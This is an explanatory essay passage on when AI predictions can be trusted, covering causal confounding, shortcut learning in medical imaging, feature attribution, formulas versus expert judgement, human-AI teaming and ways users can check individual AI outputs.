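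One of their test cases concerns a drug that appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. To use invented numbers again, suppose that young patients recover 85 percent of the time with the drug and 90 percent without it, while old patients recover 45 percent of the time with it and 50 percent without. Suppose also that 80 percent of the patients who take the drug are young, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. Then 77 percent of the patients who take the drug recover, against 58 percent of the others, because being young makes patients more likely both to take the drug and to recover.

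To estimate the drug's effect, one can work out the recovery rate in each age group and then average the rates using the age mix of all patients. In Pearl's notation, with z for age:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over all values of z

Half of these patients are young, so the formula gives a recovery rate of 65 percent if everyone takes the drug and 70 percent if nobody does. The drug is harmful. But the calculation works only if nothing besides age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Pearl points out that such data can't confirm that assumption. It has to come from what people know about patients and doctors.

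*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows that the way people collect data can also introduce confounding. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 percent of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent in Indiana. A network learned to identify the hospital system correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

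The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking images by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images. A model trained to detect pneumonia at both places scored 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's when tested separately. Recognising the hospital doesn't help rank images that all come from the same one. The model scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, though this estimate is rough because only 39 of them showed pneumonia.

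To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. With equal rates at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9 percent of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia but only 0.1 percent of the NIH patients did, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease made the model appear more accurate when tested at the hospitals it was trained on, though it performed worse in Indiana.

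Testing a model under different conditions can expose such a shortcut, but some shortcuts work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might score well at every hospital and still miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have no tube yet.

### When a forecast is enough

Many useful decisions do not require knowledge of causes. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, since carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. But a person facing a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

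They put the difference into a formula. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the direct benefit of the action. An umbrella's benefit depends on whether it rains, so estimating this term requires a prediction of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X is the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. This effect is zero for umbrellas. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂X is zero because the dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain.

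Kleinberg and colleagues give hip and knee replacement as a real example. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little for a patient who will soon die of something else. The researchers took the insurance records of 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010, trained a model on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2 percent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, about 24 percent died in that period. The researchers estimated that operating on eligible patients at ordinary risk instead of these high-risk patients would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused some of them, and a forecast is enough only if the action does not change the predicted outcome.

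Bail decisions are less clear. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial wants to predict whether that person would commit a crime if released. But court records can't show what detained people would have done if released, just as a lender's records can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Judges may also have released people for reasons that aren't in the file. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore say that getting value from such predictions requires unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

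The pneumonia model only predicted death, so it looked like an umbrella problem, but hospitals would have used it to decide whom to admit, and admission affects who dies. Mistaking such a problem for pure prediction can be hard to notice later, because acting on a prediction can make it come true. If doctors withhold treatment from patients a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that people who monitor such models should therefore focus mainly on changes in treatment and patient outcomes, and less on predictive performance.

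### What feature attribution explains

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among the facts it used. One such method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It creates thousands of variations of one patient's file, with a different age or a lower blood pressure, for example. It then runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the variations closest to the real patient most heavily. The weights are the explanation, but they apply only to patients similar to that one, and they can change with the way the software generates the variations.

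SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It reveals the features to the model one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. Since the change can depend on what the model already has, SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, S is the set of features revealed before it, and v is the model's prediction from the features revealed so far. SHAP can fill in the missing features with values from other patients and average the resulting predictions.

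Suppose a model predicts an 11 percent risk of death for the average patient. For one patient, it predicts 7 percent given only her asthma, 20 percent given only her age of 85, and 14 percent given both. Including asthma lowers the prediction by 4 points if it comes first and by 6 if it comes after age, so its average contribution is −5. Age adds 9 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes after asthma, so its average contribution is +8. Adding both contributions to the average patient's risk gives the model's prediction for her, 11 − 5 + 8 = 14. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia data, there are far too many orders to try them all, so the software takes shortcuts or samples some of them.

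The figure of −5 correctly explains the model, but it would be a dangerously misleading explanation of the disease because it makes asthma look protective. SHAP and LIME change a model's inputs and measure what happens to its output. This is a real intervention, but only on the model, so it doesn't test whether a patient who is sent home would survive.

The same problem affects advice based on an attribution. A bank might tell a rejected applicant, who in some countries has a legal right to an explanation, that her short time at her current address lowered her score. Staying there longer may raise the score without making her any more likely to repay. Attribution is more useful for finding faults. A doctor who saw −5 beside asthma would probably ask why, as the researchers did when they saw the asthma rule. (Whether explanations improve the decisions people make with a model is a separate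 question.)

### Should people use models they cannot understand?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions should not depend on explanations added to a model afterwards. She points out that such an explanation cannot match the original model completely, or the original would be unnecessary. If a simple explanation agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

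Second, she claims that people often gain nothing by using a model they cannot understand. She holds that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones when the data has meaningful features, such as age or number of convictions. One of her examples is a model that uses three rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts have used.

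The pneumonia data support her on this. Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the records of 14,199 patients with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Anyone can see from the curves how the predicted risk changes with age or heart rate. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method. The curves also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, perhaps because these patients get earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers could remove or redraw any curve that doctors judged dangerous.

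But this interpretable model had learned the asthma pattern too. People could read the model, but that did not make it causal. Those who already understood the disease could notice a mistake, but they could miss a false pattern that looked medically plausible. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also harder to extend to X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing by itself, though she and others have built image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples.

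In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should care more about whether careful tests have shown a system to be accurate and reliable at its task than about whether they can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium helps people with bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Medical theories have also supported treatments that later turned out to be useless or harmful. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand could lead to more deaths.

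London is right that we can know that something works without knowing how. But the evidence for lithium includes trials in which some patients received it and others did not, so doctors know that giving it helps even though they don't know the mechanism. The pneumonia networks had been tested only for accuracy on past patients. London's argument therefore justifies using an opaque model after a trial has shown that patients do better when doctors follow it, but gives little support to a model that has only predicted old records well. Until such a trial exists, Rudin's readable models have an advantage, because doctors can at least look for other rules like the asthma one.

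### Can language models work out new causes?

Language models complicate Pearl's argument because their training text includes the results of experiments. A model can answer that smoking causes lung cancer without analysing any data. Zečević and colleagues called such systems "causal parrots" in 2023. According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), they argued that models appear to reason about causes because they recite correlations between causal facts in their training text.

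*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) points out that most scientific studies combine known variables with new ones, so even a model that has only memorised facts can help fill in the known part of a causal diagram. The danger is that people test a model on familiar causes and then trust it with unfamiliar ones. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats deducing causal knowledge that is new to the model as a separate kind of reasoning, which it calls "level-2". Even leading models did much worse on CausalProbe-2024, a test built from news they had not seen in training.

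Some tests avoid relying on memorised facts by supplying everything the model needs. CLadder, a set of about 10,000 problems covering Pearl's three levels, gives the causal diagram and the probabilities in the question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) objects that this leaves out whether the available evidence justifies any causal conclusion, which people routinely have to judge. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that models get little practice with changed premises because they learn from text about what actually happened, which may be another reason counterfactual questions are hard for them.

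Du and colleagues gave raw data to ten models from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to draw causal conclusions. In one demonstration, the data described a drink and people's health, and the researchers changed only the drink's brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time, even when it was harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini seem to have relied on what they associated with the name, and Claude seems not to have used the data.

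On the full test, the best model, o4-mini, earned 43 percent of the points when it could write code to analyse the data. Without code, it scored 61 percent when the question named the confounder or gave similar guidance, and 18 percent when the question gave no guidance. A user who already knows what to adjust for can get much better help than one who only asks whether a treatment works.

Newer models are much better at answering a causal question once somebody has specified it. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in simulated worlds where they could request data and run experiments. On basic questions that named the effect to estimate, nine scored at least 96 percent in at least one version of the set-up.

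Twelve of the models also took a harder test, in which the output of a greenhouse, data centre or other system had dropped. Each model could run 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a repair. Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random so remembered facts about greenhouses would not help. To pass, a model had to recover at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did very well on the specified questions, passed in fewer than 4 percent.

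Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tested a correct control on its own in fewer than half of the worlds. The GPT-6 models usually did so, but often missed the right dose or a second control that the repair needed. No model repaired more than 6 percent of the systems with two independent causes. These results probably understate what the models could do in a real greenhouse, where knowledge of plants would narrow the search.

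Chen and colleagues also tried a short program, with no language model, that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested the most promising ones. It found a working repair in about 51 percent of the worlds, compared with 53 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Correlations were a good guide to what to test, and the experiments showed which changes worked. Neither the program nor the language models could reliably explain their successes. When a language model found a working repair, it explained the cause correctly only 55 percent of the time. An engineer could safely use such a repair after testing it, much as doctors use lithium, but she shouldn't rely on the model's explanation when the next fault appears.

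## Who judges better: the expert, the AI system or the two together?

People can compare how often an AI system and an expert are right, even when nobody can explain how the system reaches its conclusions. Simple formulas have matched or beaten experts in most such comparisons since the 1920s, at least on questions with a few possible answers and many recorded past cases. Experts usually do better with an AI system's advice than without it. But if the system is more accurate than the expert, letting the expert decide when to follow it usually gives worse results than using the system alone.

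### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would reoffend on parole. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that prison psychiatrists, who also made predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided.

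The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person thinks about the facts and forms an opinion, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. Both methods can use the same facts, even a nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn. Meehl counted one study in the experts' favour, but after later researchers corrected its statistics, the formulas had done at least as well as the experts in every study.

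A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia produced one of the most lopsided results. For 343 patients, a scale that added up 30 items from each patient's history and examination predicted the correct outcome, out of five, about 81 percent of the time. The psychiatric staff were right about 45 percent of the time. Some of the items were the psychiatrists' own highly subjective ratings, so the scale did better partly by using their observations.

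*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl report that 64 of the studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly tied and 8 favoured the experts. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common, although the researchers had hoped to find areas where experts excel. The experts' experience also made little difference.

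The formulas can be surprisingly crude. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used three facts about applicants to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. The facts were a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the applicant's college was. To put them on the same scale, he expressed each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, written z, and added them up:

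score = z(test) + z(grades) + z(college)

This sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though this figure covers only 23 students because the committee kept changing its rating scale. Statistically fitted weights reached only 0.38 on new students, since weights fitted to a small group partly reflect chance patterns in that group. In the larger collection of studies, fitted weights generally did better than simple sums.

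Dawes explains these results by arguing that experts are good at knowing what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded its features and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. Kuncel (2013) notes that earlier reviews consistently found the same division between gathering information and combining it.

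Experts combine facts badly partly because they are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as neurotic or psychotic from personality tests. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician, using the weight that person seemed to give each part of the test. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the clinician. The formulas were based only on the clinicians' judgements, so they contained no extra information about the illness. They did better because they always gave the same answer to the same facts. Kahneman and Klein conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that random variation in people's judgements must substantially reduce their accuracy.

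### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes know a relevant fact that a formula leaves out. In his best-known example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday should ignore the table.

Experts can claim to have found a broken leg whenever they disagree with a formula. Meehl proposed recording how often they are right when they do. In yes-or-no cases, overruling a formula improves accuracy only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases overruled. A real broken leg easily passes this test, but an interviewer's feeling that a candidate with poor scores has something special may not.

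Recht uses decision theory to explain why formulas are so hard to beat under these rules. Take all the people with the same recorded facts, and let q be the share of them who reoffend. Suppose a forecaster gives each of them the probability p of reoffending. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for people who reoffend and 0 for the rest. The average penalty is then

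q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

When forecasts are scored by their average squared error, the best single forecast for people with the same record is the share of them who reoffend. If 30 out of 100 reoffend, a forecast of 0.3 for each person has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 0 has a penalty of 0.30. An expert who sees only the recorded facts therefore can't beat the correct rate, and past cases usually provide a good estimate of it. Scoring predictions by their average penalty thus almost guarantees that statistical forecasts will do better than the expert's.

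This argument applies to the best possible formula, and the one a hospital bought may be much worse. Recht points out that medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades, although they lose their value within a few years. A model can also fail when it is used in a new place, as the pneumonia detector trained in New York and at the NIH did in Indiana.

He also objects to judging decisions only by their average results, because a family doctor or trial judge may consider benefits to a person that nobody measures. Grove and Meehl reply to a similar objection with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation works. She would not be satisfied if the surgeon refused to discuss percentages on the grounds that she is unique. They are right that she needs the percentages, but she still has to decide for herself whether ending her pain is worth a 5 percent risk of death.

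### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must be predictable enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning from experience requires immediate and accurate feedback.

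With such experience, some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests did, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman's early work did not meet the conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as strongly as before that he understood each new candidate. An expert's confidence is therefore poor evidence of accuracy.

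When the two conditions hold, an expert is worth listening to, but an AI system may still judge better, because a predictable situation with quick feedback also produces good training data. Experts are most likely to have an advantage when they notice something that nobody records, as the nurses did. Once researchers had written the signs down, other nurses could learn them and a formula could use them.

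### Does an expert with AI do better than either alone?

Many professionals say they use both formulas and their own judgement, but Grove and Meehl argue that this is impossible when the two conflict. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will fail, the school still has to admit or reject him. The outcome then depends on how well people choose between their own answer and the machine's.

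In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which yielded 370 comparisons. They looked for synergy, where the combination does better than either alone. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive g means there was synergy.

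| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice therefore helped people on average, but an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to use the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The loss from combining them was largest where the AI was stronger.

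In one study, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In the same study, people identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

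Results varied widely around the average, and many of the experiments used paid online participants and artificial tasks. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

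*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the original analysis included conditions in which participants got this feedback.

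In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its answers: +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. These figures suggest that people can use explanations if they can learn which ones tend to accompany mistakes. But none of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. Some professionals, such as claims handlers, may learn within days that they were wrong, but many others couldn't get such feedback at work. A parole board, for example, may wait years for it.

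The experiments in the original analysis were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all predate the widespread use of language models. Language models add another difficulty because the user has to describe the case. Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess with or without a 2024 language model. The models identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the full scenario directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right condition from those the model suggested. In some trials with doctors, a model alone also did better than doctors who could consult it. Newer models may respond with better questions, but accuracy on complete, well-written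 cases is still a poor guide to how well a person will do with the model.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer checks every answer and reverses those she disagrees with, which include 5 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. She corrects 30 mistakes but introduces 45, so 885 answers are right after her review.

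In general, let a be the system's accuracy, r the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that she rejects. After review, the accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Review improves on the system alone only if the mistakes it corrects outnumber those it introduces:

(1 − a)w > ar, or w/r > a/(1 − a)

To improve on a system that is 90 percent accurate, a reviewer must therefore reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right ones. The reviewer in the example rejects them at only six times the rate. If the system were 99 percent accurate, the ratio would have to be more than 99. So a reviewer who improved a system's results may make them worse after an upgrade, even if she is as skilled as before.

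The bird and hotel experiments fit this pattern. For every 100 bird pictures, the AI alone made 27 mistakes, while people and the AI together made 10. People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's mistakes, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. For every 100 hotel reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Diagnoses are harder to review than yes-or-no answers, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis does not supply the right one. If a system is 90 percent accurate and the reviewer finds the right diagnosis only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, her review improves accuracy only when she rejects wrong diagnoses at more than 18 times the rate at which she rejects right ones. This calculation counts all mistakes equally. Review that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if it prevents a few deaths but leads to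 many unnecessary blood tests.

Review can also help if people check only some of the answers. Suppose the same system is confident about 800 cases, of which it gets 784 right, and unsure about the other 200, of which it gets 116 right. If the reviewer checks only those 200, she corrects about 25 mistakes and introduces about 6. That leaves about 919 correct answers, compared with 885 when she reviews everything. This assumes that she judges the uncertain cases as well as the rest, which is optimistic if they are also hard for people.

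People could also give their judgement before seeing the AI's, and a formula could then combine the two. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a well-documented record of outperforming either alone. This fits Dawes's finding, because the expert contributes what she has noticed without having to decide how much weight to give it.

### Trusting an AI system too much or too little

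Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It differs from trust, which is an attitude towards the system as a whole. A person who accepts everything an accurate system recommends will usually be right, but she isn't distinguishing good advice from bad.

To measure this skill, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures for cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right resists the AI's wrong answer.

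Suppose a recruiter and an AI system each sort 100 applications. They are both right about 65 and both wrong about 5. Only the AI is right about 20, and only the recruiter about 10. If she switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases and keeps her own in 7 of the 10, her relative AI reliance is 60 percent and her relative self-reliance is 70 percent. She ends up with 84 right answers, more than the 75 she would have had alone but one fewer than the AI's 85. This fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, even though she does fairly well on both measures.

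Automation bias leads people to rely too much on automated aids. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, and some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag. They also followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted them. On these tasks, students without the aid did better.

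People can also rely too little on a model, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

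Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people estimating things such as the popularity of a song gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. They called this algorithm appreciation. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

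These findings are compatible because the experiments put people in different positions. Logg's participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail, so they had no particular reason to doubt it, while Dietvorst's participants had watched it make mistakes. In the cockpit experiment, the aid was usually right, and checking it took effort. The same doctor might therefore accept a new system's advice too readily, reject too much of it after one memorable mistake, and stop checking it after months without a problem.

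Telling people to be more sceptical won't necessarily help, because they may reject more of the right answers too. If the reviewer in the earlier example doubled both her rejection rates, to 10 and 60 percent, the number of right answers would fall from 885 to 870. If she halved both, it would rise to about 892, still below the 900 the system gets right on its own. To exceed 900, she has to get better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

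### What a better screen can do

Designers often try to help people do this by adding an explanation or a confidence level to the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and report no effect from explanations that showed similar examples or the features behind a prediction, or from showing the system's uncertainty. Studies have often found that explanations increase over-reliance. People may assume an answer is right just because it comes with reasons, unless they have feedback to correct them.

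The review reports better results for second opinions and for cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they accept an answer. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried three kinds of forcing. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, which is a serious drawback for any company that sells software.

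There is less evidence that deciding first helps by itself. Participants decide first in 20 of the 22 studies, but mostly because researchers need the first answer to measure whether people switch. If everyone in an experiment decides first, the results can't show what difference it makes. Writing down an answer could make people think harder about the case, but it could also make them reluctant to change their minds.

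People also check more carefully when mistakes matter to them. Raees and Papangelis give the example of an email to a boss, where a person has a strong reason to notice unprofessional wording from the AI. She has much less reason to check whether it has correctly labelled the mood of a stranger's tweet. Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people rather than specialists, often on tasks that had little to do with their own lives. To find out whether a new screen helps its radiologists, a hospital would have to record their answers before and after they see the AI's advice and count how many of their changes were right.

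## How can a user check a single AI output?

A user who can't tell good advice from bad by reading it can still compare it with something outside the AI system. The strongest check is to open the sources, redo the calculations and run the code. Signals such as the model's stated confidence, or whether it gives the same answer twice, are weaker evidence, but they take little effort to check and can show which answers most need a stronger test. For some questions, such as which of two good candidates to hire, no source contains the answer, and the user can only test how much the recommendation changes when she varies the question.

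### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a bakery needs a van for four years and the owner asks a language model whether to lease or buy one. The model recommends leasing. It writes that a lease costs $450 a month, while the same van costs $38,000 to buy and should sell for about $14,000 after four years. It links to a dealer's price list and a page of used-van prices.

To check this answer, the owner splits it into claims she can verify separately. She opens the price list to confirm that it exists, covers this van and shows these prices, and does the same for the resale value. Then she redoes the sums. Leasing costs 48 × 450 = $21,600, and buying costs 38,000 − 14,000 = $24,000, so leasing saves $2,400 if the prices are right.

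Confirming that a link works exposes only invented sources, like the non-existent court cases that some lawyers have cited. A real source can still fail to support the claim. For example, a page cited for the price of a used van might cover vans with half the mileage. If the output is a program, the user should test it on inputs whose correct results she already knows, since a program can run without an error message and still give wrong answers. The model's account of its own reasoning can't replace these checks, because it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

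Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. Finding a relevant sentence in a 300-page contract is slow, but confirming it takes a minute if the model gives the page number. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that producing a valid answer is harder because it implicitly requires judging every candidate answer, while checking requires judging only one.

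Other outputs take about as much work to check as to produce. If an AI patent search finds no existing patent on a design, the user has to repeat the search to be sure. She can check each sentence in a summary of the contract against the page it came from, but somebody has to read all 300 pages to know whether the summary includes everything important.

Checking each claim in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. Suppose everything the AI says about the van is true, but it doesn't mention that the lease allows only 10,000 miles a year and charges 20 cents for each extra mile. If the bakery drives 20,000 miles a year, it will pay another $8,000 over four years. Leasing then costs $29,600, which is $5,600 more than buying. The owner is more likely to notice the omission if she lists what the decision depends on (price, mileage, repairs, insurance) before she reads the answer,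 and then looks for each item.

A model may also answer a different question from the one the user meant. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Someone else who saw only the question and answer could not detect the mistake.

### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making when

chance of an error × cost of the error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

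If an answer has a 2 percent chance of containing an error that would cost $5,000, and a check would find that error 90 percent of the time, the check is worth up to 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.9 = $90. It would make sense to pay an accountant $60 to look over the answer, but not $240.

The rule works best for individual claims, because an error matters only if it would change what the user does. The bakery's owner doesn't need the exact resale value, because on the model's figures, buying would become cheaper than leasing only if the van sold for more than $16,400. An error of a few hundred dollars would not affect her decision. The mileage limit could change her decision, and she can find it in the lease within minutes.

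The chance of finding an error depends on the kind of check. Almost any wrong price will show up when the accountant opens the dealer's price list, but rereading the answer will catch very few, because a false price reads as smoothly as a true one. The rule also leaves out the expected cost of rejecting correct answers, which should be subtracted from the $90 if the accountant sometimes makes that mistake.

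Users rarely know the chance of an error in advance. Signals from the model can help them estimate it and decide where to spend their time.

### Asking the same question several times

A model that doesn't know an answer will often give different answers when asked again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a similar but wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call wrong answers that vary arbitrarily "confabulations", to distinguish them from mistakes a model makes consistently.

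Simply comparing the wording would raise too many alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measure disagreement in meaning:

1. They ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it selects its words.
2. They group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
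3. They calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers with meaning c, and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over all the meanings

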